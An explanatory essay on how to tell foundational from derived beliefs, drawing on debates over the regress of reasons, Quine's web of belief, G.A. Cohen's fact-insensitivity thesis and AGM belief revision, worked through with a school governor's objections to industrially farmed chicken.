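# Foundational and derived beliefs: how to tell which beliefs the rest of a view depends on

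## What it means for one belief to rest on another

A belief system is a person's or a group's beliefs together with the relations of support and conflict among them. Some of these beliefs are derived, meaning that the person holds them because other beliefs support them. A belief is foundational if the person does not base it on any other belief. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued over whether knowledge needs foundations. The argument matters in practice because what a belief rests on determines which news or arguments should change it.

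Suppose a city council proposes to charge drivers for entering the centre, and two residents, Ines and Paul, both oppose the plan. Ines thinks the charge would not reduce traffic, because most people who drive in have no other way of getting to work. Paul thinks that streets belong to everybody and that it is wrong to ration them by ability to pay. The council then runs a six-month trial, and traffic falls by a quarter. Ines has lost her reason for opposing the charge, and unless she has another she should change her mind. Paul can accept every figure from the trial and still oppose the charge, since he never said it would fail. The trial may even support his objection, because poorer drivers stayed at home. An argument about fairness might change his mind, for example that bus passengers, who are poorer still, have been delayed for years by the drivers' congestion. That argument would not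 have answered Ines's objection, which was about whether the charge would reduce traffic.

Ines's opposition rests on her belief about traffic because she opposes the charge on account of that belief. It wouldn't be enough for the belief to be a good reason to oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes having a reason for a belief from believing on the basis of that reason, and people often do the first without the second. Paul may have a study that casts doubt on congestion charges and quote it whenever the subject comes up, but if he would oppose the charge just as firmly without the study, his opposition does not rest on it.

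Support can also fail in two places: in the premise, or in the connection between the premise and the conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone predicts that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, then admits that the cancer is only a hunch. The prediction is unjustified because its premise is. Someone else makes the same prediction because the "lifeline" on Fred's palm is short. The line is short, but this person has no reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life, so the prediction is still unjustified. When the conclusion is a verdict, meaning a judgement about a particular case or policy, the belief that connects the premise to it is called a bridging premise. Ines's bridging premise is that a charge that does not cut traffic is not worth having. If she decided that the revenue alone would justify the charge, her opposition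 would lose its support even if her belief about traffic did not change.

Philosophers disagree about whether the connection between two beliefs always has to be a further belief. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, sets out a difficulty that goes back to Lewis Carroll. If nobody can infer Q from P without the extra premise that P makes Q probable, then nobody can infer Q from those two premises without another premise about them, and so on forever. At some point a person probably just has to see that one thing bears on another. So even a careful list of someone's reasons will not state everything that connects those reasons to the belief.

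### Where the reasons stop

If a neighbour asks Ines why she thinks commuters have no alternative, she points to the bus timetable. If he asks why she trusts the timetable, she says that the buses she took last winter kept to it, and if he presses her on that she appeals to her memory. The regress of reasons is the problem of how such a series could end well. Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, states it as four propositions, each plausible alone:

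1. Some beliefs have justification.
2. A belief has justification only if some other belief serves as a reason for it.
3. A belief can serve as such a reason only if it has justification itself.
4. If A serves as a reason for B, then B cannot serve, directly or indirectly, as a reason for A.

Together the propositions imply that an endless series of justified beliefs supports every justified belief. Infinitists accept this. When critics object that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs, infinitists reply that the further reasons need only be available, just as a person is ready to agree that 1,027,903 − 13 = 1,027,890 without ever having considered it. Hasan answers that lengthening the series only adds more beliefs and brings nobody closer to the truth. Universal sceptics deny proposition 1.

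A few philosophers deny proposition 3 and let chains of reasons end in things that a person or a society simply posits. Van Cleve places Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* in this group, since it treats some convictions as hinges for the rest of inquiry. Hasan calls the position "garbage foundationalism". If someone has no grounds for thinking that aliens have abducted every human over six feet tall, that belief can't justify him in thinking that they abducted him, even if he is over six feet tall. That seems right about what people ought to believe, but chains that end in garbage are fairly common in what people do believe. A person can base a great deal of reasoning on a hunch or something a grandfather used to say, and that belief is then foundational in the person's system whether or not there are good grounds for it.

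Foundationalists deny proposition 2. They hold that some beliefs are justified without support from any other belief, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these. They appeal to examples as well as to the regress. A person with a headache believes that her head hurts, and it is hard to say what other belief she could be relying on. The belief that two marbles are twice as many as one seems similar. These examples make a good case that such beliefs exist, but they do much less to show that all other justified beliefs depend on them. Foundationalists still need the regress argument to show that.

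Coherentists deny proposition 4. They have in mind a large web in which every belief draws on many others, and few of them defend a tight circle in which A supports B and B supports A. Van Cleve gives an example. A man seems to remember seeing a skunk last night and also smelling one. He seems to remember that the lid was on the dustbin when he went to bed, and this morning the bin is on its side with rubbish everywhere. Each item is more probable given the rest than it would be alone. He could lose any one of them, such as the smell, and still have good reason to think that a skunk had come by. A belief can therefore be well supported without depending on any single other belief.

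The standard objection to coherentism is that a good fairy tale is also coherent. Elgin, in *Weaving the Web of Belief*, a reply to van Cleve, thinks this underrates how demanding coherence is. Her example is a mental patient who believes that he is Napoleon in exile. He can take the nurses for courtiers and the sceptics for conspirators, but he must also believe that he and everyone around him are speaking French and that the electric lights are oil lamps, and he cannot explain the lift or the television. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks coherence is easy to achieve, but it seems to borrow from foundationalism. The lift is a problem for the patient only if his experience of riding in it gives him some reason to believe it is real before anyone asks how well that belief fits with his others.

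### Weak foundationalism

That thought leads to a middle position, weak foundationalism. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, in a definition van Cleve quotes, says weak foundationalists hold that basic beliefs have "only a very low degree of epistemic justification on their own". This is too little for the beliefs to count as knowledge or serve as premises, so coherence has to raise it. Susan Haack compares this to a crossword, where the clues give each entry some initial plausibility and the crossing entries then confirm it or force the solver to rub it out.

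The usual model for asking how much initial credibility coherence needs is a pair of independent witnesses who give the same answer. Let each be right with probability p, let the question have n possible answers, all equally likely at the outset, and let a mistaken witness be equally likely to give any of the wrong ones. A formula of Michael Huemer's, which van Cleve discusses, gives the probability that the agreed answer is true as (n − 1)p² divided by (n − 1)p² + (1 − p)². Two witnesses who are each right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question reach 0.69 when they agree. Witnesses who are right only 30 per cent of the time reach 0.62 if there were ten possible answers and about 0.95 if there were a hundred, since two people are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer out of ninety-nine. So agreement can make a report well supported even if it was initially more likely false than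 true. But if p equals 1/n, the level of pure guessing, the formula gives 1/n, so agreement adds no support. In this model, coherence can therefore increase credibility that reports already have but can't create it.

Van Cleve thinks the foundations have to be stronger than that. The witnesses' agreement counts only if they really testified. If the courtroom might be a dream, their agreement shows little, so beliefs such as "I seem to remember this" need high credibility of their own, though he doesn't require certainty. Elgin replies that even these beliefs can be doubtful. A traveller on a station platform is unsure whether she seems to hear a distant whistle or only imagines it. Nobody else looks up, no train arrives, and she remembers that she is prone to wishful thinking, so she concludes that she did not even seem to hear it. The case shows that coherence can overturn a belief about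 one's own experience, but not that such beliefs usually start out weak.

Both sides of the dispute treat a belief's independence from other beliefs as a matter of degree, and this agreement matters more than the dispute for tracing what a view depends on. A belief can have some credibility of its own and get the rest from other beliefs, so losing their support lowers its credibility without eliminating it.

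### Quine's web

The regress concerns where support comes from, but we can also ask what happens when a belief has to be given up. The American philosopher Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, compared the whole of human belief, from geography to logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with our beliefs, some belief must change, but the experience does not determine which. A woman who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street walks down it and sees only wooden ones. She can give up that belief, decide that she is hallucinating, or, at the extreme, amend the laws of logic so that no conflict arises. "Any statement can be held true come what may," Quine wrote, if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere. By the same reasoning, no statement is immune to revision. Some people had even proposed dropping the law of excluded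 middle, on which every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics.

In practice the woman gives up the brick houses, and Quine attributed this to "our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible". He later called it a maxim of minimum mutilation, and formal theories of belief revision are attempts to make it exact. Elgin describes physicists following it. Newton's law F = ma applies easily to a billiard ball, which keeps the same parts as it moves. In a viscous fluid, molecules move in and out of any small region, so the law fails there if an object must keep its parts to remain the same object. Physicists kept the law by letting the molecules of a fluid "particle" come and go, provided the average mass inside stays constant. They changed what counts as one object over time rather than change a formula on which much else in mechanics depends.

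Van Cleve objects that at least one principle, the law of non-contradiction, cannot be revised. Without it, a person could accept the wooden houses alongside the brick ones and see no problem, and no experience would ever force a change. Elgin does not agree that the law is unrevisable, though she too would always rather revise something else. Van Cleve's argument is strong for that law, since conflict between beliefs makes little sense without it, but it does not extend to views about taxes or free will.

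Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, argues that neither resistance to change nor generality explains why revising a central belief would disturb so much. People are also reluctant to give up plain observations, but for a nearly opposite reason, which is that observations tie the system to the world. Generality is not enough because someone can stop believing that all swans are white and keep every belief about the white swans on the local pond. Even a person who rejects excluded middle can still accept "Tom is tall or Tom is not tall" on the ground that Tom is tall.

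On Carlson's reading of Quine, logic is central because people use it to reach and connect their other beliefs. If a mathematician accepts a theorem only because she derived it by a certain rule, and she then rejects the rule, she has to find another reason for the theorem or give it up. Newton's second law depends on calculus in a similar way, because acceleration is an instantaneous rate of change and calculus gives that idea a precise meaning. A physicist who kept the law and rejected calculus would not contradict himself, but he could no longer explain how the law could be true. Carlson also points out that this one-way dependence is compatible with Quine's claim that we can test our beliefs against experience only as a whole.

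### Four things people mean by "foundational"

The word "foundational" has at least four meanings. It can mean that a belief rests on nothing else. It can mean that the belief is load-bearing, which means that it has a large load. A belief's load is how much of the rest of the system would lose support or change if the person gave the belief up. "Foundational" can also mean that the belief is entrenched, so that its holder gives it up only reluctantly when some belief has to be given up. And people often call a belief foundational merely because it is general. The laws of logic are load-bearing, entrenched and general, and many foundationalists would add that some of these laws rest on nothing else. Perhaps that is why the four meanings are so easy to confuse, but ordinary beliefs can have some of these properties without the others.

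A traveller on a station platform who thinks she hears a whistle has a belief that rests on no other. It is about a single moment, she drops it within minutes, and hardly any of her other beliefs change when she does.

Hasan's belief that today is Sunday supports other beliefs, at least for the day. It is his reason for believing that the bank is closed, and he might also infer from it that no post will come and that his children don't need to get up for school. Yet it is a particular belief, he probably got it from a calendar or from remembering that yesterday was Saturday, and one glance at his phone could easily make him give it up.

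A belief can be entrenched even when little else depends on it. Elgin describes a father who blames his daughter's dismal grades on her teachers' failure to recognise her quirky brilliance. He overlooks her unfinished homework and terrible study habits, which he would mention at once if the grades were his paperboy's. His explanation concerns only one child and rests on his belief that she is brilliant. Little else depends on the explanation. If he gave it up, he could keep all his views about how children do well at school, and they would fit together better than they do now. Minimum mutilation, the principle of disturbing as few of one's other beliefs as possible, therefore cannot explain why he holds on to it. How firmly someone holds a belief is poor evidence of how much depends on it.

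A belief can be general and still be derived from other beliefs. "All swans are white" covers every swan that has ever lived, but a European who had seen only white swans would have inferred it from those sightings and based almost no other beliefs on it. They could have dropped it after seeing a single black swan.

Anyone can tell how general a belief is from the sentence that states it. The other three properties are hidden, and finding them requires answering four questions about the belief. What supports it, in the sense that the person would hold it less firmly, or not at all, without that support? What other beliefs does it support? How much of the rest of the system would lose support or change without it? When it conflicts with another of the person's beliefs, which would the person give up first?

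## Tracing a position back to the beliefs that support it

The simplest way to find out what supports a belief is to ask the person who holds it, and then to ask the same question about the answer. It helps to take the questions in a fixed order:

1. State the position as one sentence, definite enough for somebody to disagree with it.
2. Ask why the person believes it, and write down each reason separately.
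3. Mark which reasons are factual and which are moral.
4. Where there are several reasons, ask whether they work only together or whether each would be enough alone.
5. Supply the bridging premise. If someone could accept every stated reason and still reject the position without contradicting herself, a premise is missing.
6. Ask why again about each premise, and stop when the answer no longer cites anything further.

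Ruth, a governor of a primary school, says school dinners are a disgrace. People could agree with that for many unrelated reasons, so another governor asks what she means, and she says schools should stop buying chicken from industrial farms. Her reason is that buying this chicken is wrong. Someone could accept that and still think a school with a tight budget should buy whatever is cheapest, so she must also believe schools should not buy what it is wrong to buy.

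When her colleague asks why buying the chicken is wrong, Ruth gives two answers. One is that industrial farming causes great suffering. This supports her conclusion only if she also accepts two moral premises: that suffering is bad whoever suffers it, and that we should not cause serious harm for a small benefit. Someone who thinks that only human suffering matters could accept everything Ruth believes about the farms and keep buying chicken.

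Her other answer is that industrial farming breeds drug-resistant infections. These infections harm people, so the only moral premise she needs is the rule against causing serious harm. This argument gives her belief independent support, which is a second line of reasons for holding it if the first fails. The independence is only partial, because both lines use the rule about harm.

Ruth has two reasons for thinking that hens suffer. She trusts the published research on them, and she once visited a farm and saw birds in distress. Either would be enough to convince her. To conclude that industrial farming causes a great deal of suffering, she also needs to know how industrial farms keep their hens.

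The table maps these beliefs. "With" and "and" join premises that work only together, and "or" separates lines of support that would each be enough alone.

| Label | Belief | Kind | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Published animal research is reliable | Standard of evidence | Premise |
| O1 | I have seen hens in distress | Factual | Premise |
| C | How industrial farms keep hens | Factual | Premise |
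| F1 | Suffering is bad whoever suffers it | Moral | Premise |
| F2 | Do not cause serious harm for a small benefit | Moral | Premise |
| A | Industrial farming breeds drug-resistant infections | Factual | Premise |
| S | Schools should not buy what it is wrong to buy | Moral | Premise |
| M | There are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion | Metaethical | Premise |
| D1 | Hens suffer | Factual | E1, or O1 |
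| D2 | Industrial farming causes great suffering | Factual | D1 with C |
| D3 | Buying its chicken is wrong | Moral | F1, F2 and D2; or F2 with A |
| D4 | Schools should stop buying it | Moral | D3 with S |

M belongs to metaethics, the study of what morality is. Ruth believes M but did not mention it when she gave her reasons, so the map shows no other belief that depends on it. Her moral beliefs may still depend on it, and asking her why she holds them cannot rule that out.

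The premises are the beliefs Ruth had reached when her colleague stopped asking questions, and some of them are not foundational. Ruth presumably learned about the infections from a newspaper or a documentary, and her colleague could have asked about that too. The map also leaves out some things she takes for granted, such as that a cheaper dinner is only a small benefit.

### Cohen's argument for a further principle

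Ruth might resist the fifth step by saying that the hens' suffering is itself a reason not to buy the chicken, and that she needs no principle to connect the two. The political philosopher G.A. Cohen argued that there is always such a principle, in the article *Facts and Principles* (2003) and the book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). He defined a principle as a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and a fact as any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. His thesis was that if any facts support any principles, then principles that depend on no facts explain why.

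Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out the three premises of the argument:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. This explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, which the person would still accept if she stopped believing the fact.
3. The series of more ultimate principles does not go on forever, and soon reaches one that depends on no fact.

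Cohen's main example is a person who believes that we should keep our promises. Her reason is the fact that people can pursue their projects successfully only if others keep their promises to them. When Cohen asks why this fact supports keeping promises, she answers that we should help people to pursue their projects. She could still believe this principle if she discovered that broken promises don't harm anyone's projects, but the principle may depend on some other fact. Ronzoni and Valentini take the example one step further in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Perhaps she thinks we should help people with their projects because people can be happy only if they can pursue them. A more basic principle, that we should promote people's happiness, then explains why that fact matters. If she has no factual reason for promoting happiness, the chain of reasons ends with that principle.

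Cohen took the first premise to be self-evident and gave three reasons for the third, which da Costa (2024) quotes in full in *Rescuing the Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*. Cohen doubted that anyone could construct a credible chain of more than about five principles. He thought that few people believe in an infinite number of principles. He also argued that a person who could never finish giving her reasons would not know why she holds the principle she started with, whereas he meant the thesis to apply only to people who have a clear grasp of what their principles are and why they hold them. This condition is demanding, because many people have never asked themselves why promises matter and may work out the chain for the first time while somebody is questioning them.

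Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which Cohen supported only with a challenge to find a counterexample. Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, defends the premise with David Miller's idea that the further principle completes an inference, which would make the principle a bridging premise. The fact that selfish people make it impossible to maximise utility does not by itself imply anything about what they should do. If we add the principle that people should maximise utility, it follows that selfish people should try to change.

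Johannsen's reading also helps with an objection from Ypi (2012). If every fact that supports something needs a separate explanation of why it does, then the explaining principle seems to need one as well, and so on without end. Johannsen replies that the fact needed a further principle because it could not entail a principle alone. Once the premises entail the conclusion, no further premise is missing. Asking for another would repeat the tortoise's mistake in Lewis Carroll's story, which started the regress about inference. Cohen himself said he was explaining why a fact supports a principle, not adding a premise that logic demands. Da Costa, who also defends him, thinks it is a mistake to read the thesis as a claim about deduction.

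### How informative the last step is

A premise that merely completes the inference is always available. From any fact F and the sentence "if F, then we should do this", it follows that we should do this.

In *Cohen to the Rescue*, Pogge distinguishes two kinds of fact-sensitivity. A principle is internally fact-sensitive if its content refers to facts, and externally fact-sensitive if it applies only when certain facts hold. "When food is scarce, share it equally" is internally fact-sensitive because it refers to scarcity, but a person can accept it even when food is plentiful. "Share food equally" is externally fact-sensitive if the person who holds it means it only for a world where food is scarce. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept ultimate principles of the internal kind. But anyone can make an external condition internal by writing it into the principle, so it is not clear how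 much Cohen's thesis rules out.

Kofman (2012) develops this point furthest in *How Insensitive*. Suppose someone thinks we should turn off the lights when we leave a room, because lighting an empty room wastes electricity. The principle "Waste is wrong" explains why that fact matters, because it is more general and covers food and water too. She is also committed to the principle "If lighting an empty room wastes electricity, turn off the lights when you leave." She would accept this even if the lights used no electricity, so it too counts as a principle that does not depend on the fact, but it only restates her original view. Kofman argues that Cohen's thesis looks more plausible than it is because his examples mix principles that explain why a fact matters with principles that only restate the view.

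Kofman adds that the short versions of most principles leave out necessary qualifications. For example, a promise may not bind someone who made it under coercion or who would cause certain kinds of harm by keeping it. The full principle about promises therefore has a long list of conditions, and in the corresponding fact-free principle the same conditions follow an "if".

One can test whether a principle is empty by checking whether it decides any case besides the one that prompted it. This is a better test than the principle's grammar, since "Help the needy" and "If someone is needy, help them" are equivalent, as Kofman points out. Kofman's example is the judgement that George ought to visit his mother in hospital. Saying that anyone identical to George and in his situation ought to visit adds nothing, but a principle about what close relatives can do for each other in illness would explain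 the judgement and apply to other families.

Cohen could reply that he claimed only that the chain ends in a principle that depends on no facts, and that an empty conditional is such a principle. That saves his thesis but makes it much less interesting. His argument is stronger where he shows that the search can turn up something a writer had overlooked. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, held that inequalities are just if they benefit the worst off, and he reassured critics that in a competitive economy with open opportunities the resulting inequalities would not be excessive. Cohen observed that no inequality could count as excessive unless some further principle made inequality bad in itself. Kofman accepts this criticism of Rawls but rejects Cohen's general thesis.

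If Ruth could offer only the empty conditional that nobody should buy chicken from farms that treat hens like that, we would still learn that D3 does not rest on a general principle such as F1. Kofman notes that some philosophers, including H.A. Prichard and Jonathan Dancy, think the best candidates for foundational moral beliefs are particular judgements such as "Harming this baby is wrong".

### Chains that end in a rule of method

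Ronzoni and Valentini accept that chains of justification end in principles that depend on no facts, but they deny that these have to be moral principles. They defend constructivism, the view that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure would select them. Rawls's procedure, the original position, asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A constructivist thinks we should act on the principles such a procedure selects because using the procedure is the best way to justify principles without assuming that there are independent moral facts. The constructivist thinks we should avoid that assumption because nobody has a compelling proof for or against such facts. The lack of proof matters because, in building any theory, we should not start from claims that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. This last principle depends on no facts,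 but it is about how to theorise, whereas Cohen's ultimate principles tell people directly how to act.

Cohen answered that the procedure itself rests on a moral principle, since Rawls designed it to treat people as free and equal. Ronzoni and Valentini reply that equality can enter the procedure as a requirement of reason. They imagine people who need to coordinate but disagree about how. One wants a hierarchy, one thinks all ginger-haired people should get a larger share, and one wants equality. None can prove the others wrong, so it would be irrational for any of them to impose their own view, and they have to look for rules that each can regard as justified.

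I doubt this needs no moral premise.

 

Cohen could have given that answer, and he would have had a point. A person who imposes her view while admitting that she cannot prove it does not seem to have made a mistake about the evidence. If she has done anything wrong, she has denied other people a justification she owed them, which is a moral charge. Ronzoni and Valentini say that they have only sketched how a rule of method could produce a principle of action. They add that if Cohen counted their last principle as a moral one, the dispute might be mostly about terminology. Even so, a questioner should not stop at the first general moral principle, because a chain of moral reasons can lead to a person's standards of evidence.

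### What the chain leaves open

Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, grants that some true and substantial principles depend on no facts, but argues that they settle too little. Cohen believed that there are many ultimate principles and no method for combining them when they conflict. "Discursively indefensible trade-offs are our fate," he wrote. Rossi discusses Cohen's example of council tax, a British property tax that rises in bands. Cohen thought the bands unjust, citing the principle that the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens. But he defended this verdict with intuitive judgements about further hypothetical cases rather than deducing it from the principle. Rossi asks what the principle contributes if every verdict needs a new intuition anyway.

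Cohen could reply with a distinction that Mandle (2009) describes in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*. Fundamental principles state our ultimate convictions, while a society adopts rules of regulation for their effects, given the facts and sometimes values other than justice. A fundamental principle can then support a rule without being enough to decide whether to adopt it. Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, adds that such principles tell people to do something to the extent that they reasonably can, so two of them can favour different actions without contradiction. This shows that someone can consistently hold several ultimate principles, but not how to weigh them. Ruth faces the same difficulty with F2, which does not settle how small a benefit has to be. A governor who accepts F1, F2 and D2 could still reject D3 because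 he thinks cheap protein matters a great deal to poor families.

D4 also depends on a belief about what is possible, that there is other food for schools to buy. Ruth would have to give up D4 if she learned that there wasn't. Cohen denied that possibility is a ground for a principle because, he argued, being able to do something is no more a reason to do it than a reason not to. Rossi is not convinced, because he thinks one fact might partly ground several incompatible principles. Whoever is right, Ruth would never offer this belief as a reason for D4, so asking her why she holds D4 will probably not reveal it.

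Mandle objects that people justify general principles by particular judgements as well as the other way round. Tom Hurka, in a comment on Mandle's post, answers that Cohen was explaining why principles are true, not how we discover them. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we find out about gravity by watching things fall. That is a fair defence of Cohen, but in a person's belief system a particular judgement may still support a general principle. Da Costa reports an example from Robert Jubb in which someone believes that we should help people with their projects only because this explains why we should keep promises. If she gave up the duty to keep promises, she would give up the more general principle too. The general principle is therefore her derived belief, even if it comes last in Cohen's chain. So after supplying a bridging premise, a questioner still has to ask whether the person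 holds the position because of it.

### How tracing goes wrong

People sometimes give reasons that they thought of only when somebody asked. This tends to show when a reason turns out to be wrong. A person whose belief depended on it will hesitate, or at least become less sure. If she immediately gives one new reason after another and stays just as confident, probably none of them was supporting the belief. A person with independent reasons may also keep her belief when one of them fails, as Ruth would keep D3 if she turned out to be wrong about the infections. But Ruth named both lines of support before anyone had attacked either. Writing down all the reasons at the start therefore helps to tell the two cases apart.

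The person may be sincere. Utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise happiness, and Johannsen discusses Cohen's example of the objection that it might require us to bring back slavery. Proof that slavery would never maximise happiness should satisfy a critic who is worried about that risk. Another critic might use the same words but find the proof irrelevant, because she thinks greater happiness would not be a good reason for slavery even if slavery produced it. She may not notice that she holds this second objection until somebody answers the first.

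A missing bridging premise becomes apparent when two people agree on every stated reason but disagree about the conclusion. Another governor might accept everything Ruth believes about hens and infections, but say that one school's order makes no difference to how many birds the farms raise. Her map contains no reply to him, because she had taken it for granted that buying the chicken contributes to the harm. The questioner can also supply the wrong premise. "All use of animals is wrong" would complete Ruth's argument, but she doesn't believe it if she happily eats eggs from a neighbour's garden. The questioner should look for a premise that completes the inference and fits her other judgments.

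A slogan can look like a foundational belief because nobody wants to argue with it. If Ruth had said that food should be natural, her colleague could have asked whether she objects to pasteurised milk. If she had dismissed the question and kept her view about chicken, the slogan would not have been supporting that view. Almost everyone accepts that cruelty is wrong, but people who disagree about chicken farming disagree about whether it is cruel, so accepting the principle doesn't bring them closer to agreement. Kofman thinks that many of the most abstract moral principles are like this, and that they are certain only because they have so little content. F1 has more content, since plenty of people deny that a hen's suffering matters, and if Ruth accepts F1, she needs something to say about fishing and the mousetraps in the school kitchen.

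## Removing a belief to see which others lose their support

Ruth's map records what each of her beliefs depends on. To find out how much depends on a given belief, we can delete it and count the derived beliefs that no longer have any support. Computer programs that draw long series of conclusions have to do something similar to identify which conclusions to withdraw when a premise is removed. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes a system for this purpose that Doyle published in 1979.

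Doyle's system stores beliefs and reasons separately. A reason lists the beliefs the program must hold, the beliefs it must not hold, and the belief that follows if both conditions are met. A premise has a reason with both lists empty, so the program holds it unconditionally. The second list lets the program make assumptions. For example, Ruth might assume that the school cook will agree to change supplier unless she hears that he has refused. If she hears this, she drops the assumption and anything she concluded from it alone.

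The system keeps a derived belief only if a non-circular argument leads to it from beliefs that need no support. Ruth's map contains no assumptions of the "unless" kind, so anyone can run the test on it by hand:

1. Write down every reason, with the beliefs it uses and the belief it supports.
2. Delete the belief under test, along with every reason for it.
3. Start again from the remaining premises, as though nobody had drawn any conclusions yet.
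4. Add a derived belief as soon as all the beliefs in one of its reasons are in place.
5. Stop when there is nothing more to add. Any derived belief that has not come back has lost its support.

Rebuilding the remaining beliefs from the premises after removing one prevents any from surviving on circular support alone. Suppose Ruth trusts a farming magazine because a vet recommends it. She trusts the vet because a friend vouched for him, and also because the magazine praises him. If she stops trusting her friend, her trust in the vet and her trust in the magazine still support each other. But rebuilding from the premises restores neither, because each needs the other to be in place first.

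### What each belief on the map carries

The map has eight premises and four derived beliefs. The table gives the result of deleting each premise alone and of deleting some together.

| Deleted | Derived beliefs lost | Number lost |
|---|---|---|
| F2 (do not cause serious harm for a small benefit) | D3, D4 | 2 |
| C (how industrial farms keep hens) | D2 | 1 |
| S (schools should not buy what it is wrong to buy) | D4 | 1 |
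| E1, O1, F1, A or M alone | None | 0 |
| E1 and O1 (the research and the farm visit) | D1, D2 | 2 |
| F1 and A (suffering is bad whoever suffers it; the infections) | D3, D4 | 2 |
| C and A | D2, D3, D4 | 3 |
| E1, O1 and A | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 4 |

F2 has the largest load of any single premise, because both of Ruth's arguments against buying the chicken depend on it. Without F2, she would still believe that industrial farming causes great suffering, but she would have no reason to think it wrong to buy from the farms. If she gave up C instead, she could no longer conclude that the farms cause great suffering, but she would still object to buying the chicken because of the infections.

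F1 is as good a candidate for a foundational belief as any on the map, but deleting it removes none of Ruth's derived beliefs, because the infections independently support D3. Before she heard about the infections, deleting F1 would have removed D3 and D4, so a single news story may have reduced F1's load from two to zero. A belief that rests on no others can therefore have a load of zero. Derived beliefs can also have a load, since deleting D1 removes D2 and deleting D3 removes D4.

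Testing premises one at a time can be misleading. E1 and O1 each have a load of zero because either is enough to convince Ruth that hens suffer, but if she loses both, she also loses two derived beliefs. For three of the 28 possible pairs of premises (E1 with O1, F1 with A, and C with A), removing both premises together eliminates more derived beliefs than the total from removing each separately. The premises in each of these pairs are on different sides of an "or" in the map, so it makes sense to look for an "or" first and then test the premises on either side together.

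These counts cover only the beliefs on the map. F1 probably also supports views about fishing and mousetraps, and S might affect where the school buys its uniforms. M scored zero but may support beliefs that aren't on the map. The counts also depend on how finely someone divides the beliefs, since D4 could be one verdict or a separate verdict for every dish on the menu. The counts are useful for comparing beliefs on the same map, but not for comparing Ruth's beliefs with another governor's.

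### Choosing what to give up

The deletion test requires someone to decide first which belief to delete, but often a person knows only that they must give up some conclusion. Suppose Ruth becomes convinced that there is nothing wrong with buying the chicken. She can't give up D3 alone, because her premises still imply it. She has to give up at least one premise too, and logic does not determine which.

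Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known theory of such choices in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. They represented a person's beliefs by a set of sentences, K, which already contains everything that follows logically from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways of changing such a set:

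- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough to keep the set consistent. The usual definition is K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p is the negation of p. The person first stops believing that p is false and then adds p.

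Contraction, or removing a belief, is the hard part because there are usually several ways to do it. Gärdenfors proposed choosing among them by ordering beliefs by entrenchment, where p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q. The ordering must satisfy five conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | If r is at least as entrenched as q, and q as p, then r is at least as entrenched as p |
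| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | A belief is at least as entrenched as anything that implies it |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p & q) or q ≤ (p & q) | "Both p and q" is at least as entrenched as one of the two |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p is not in K if and only if p ≤ q for every q | The sentences at the bottom are exactly the ones the person does not believe |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the very top |

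Dominance holds because nobody can consistently give up q and keep a belief that implies it. Conjunctiveness holds because giving up "both p and q" means giving up at least one of them. If we treat the links on Ruth's map as logical implications, dominance means that a derived belief can be harder to give up than any of the premises that support it. E1 and O1 each imply that hens suffer, so D1 is at least as entrenched as either of them and may be more entrenched than both.

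Huber (2013) gives a simple example of this ordering in *Belief Revision I*. Sophia believes, from least to most entrenched, that it will be sunny on Wednesday, that it will rain on Tuesday, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. On Monday she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days. Wednesday can't be sunny if forecasts are always reliable, so she gives up the less entrenched belief, that Wednesday will be sunny, and keeps the other two. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. She has to decide whether forecasts are unreliable or she misheard this one, but her old ordering covered only her old beliefs, and AGM has no rule for producing a new ordering. Later writers have proposed several such rules.

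To apply the theory to Ruth, we need to know which sets of premises lead to D3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a kernel as a set of beliefs that implies a given belief when no smaller part of the set does. D3 has three kernels:

- F2 and A
- F1, F2, C and E1
- F1, F2, C and O1

Ruth has to give up at least one member of each. F2 is in all three, so giving up F2 is enough. If she keeps F2, she has to give up A and also break the argument from suffering, by giving up F1, or C, or both E1 and O1.

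Under the theory, Ruth may have to give up a premise that is more entrenched than the ones she keeps. Suppose she is more reluctant to give up F2 than either F1 or A, and that doubting C, E1 or O1 is out of the question. To keep F2, she would have to give up both F1 and A, and with them the belief that at least one of the two is true, "F1 or A". By dominance, "F1 or A" is at least as entrenched as either belief alone, and it may well be more entrenched than F2. Ruth can imagine being wrong about whether a hen's suffering matters, or about the infections, but she would be astonished to be wrong about both. If "F1 or A" is more entrenched than F2, she gives up F2 and can keep F1 and A. If it is less entrenched, she gives up F1 and A and keeps F2.

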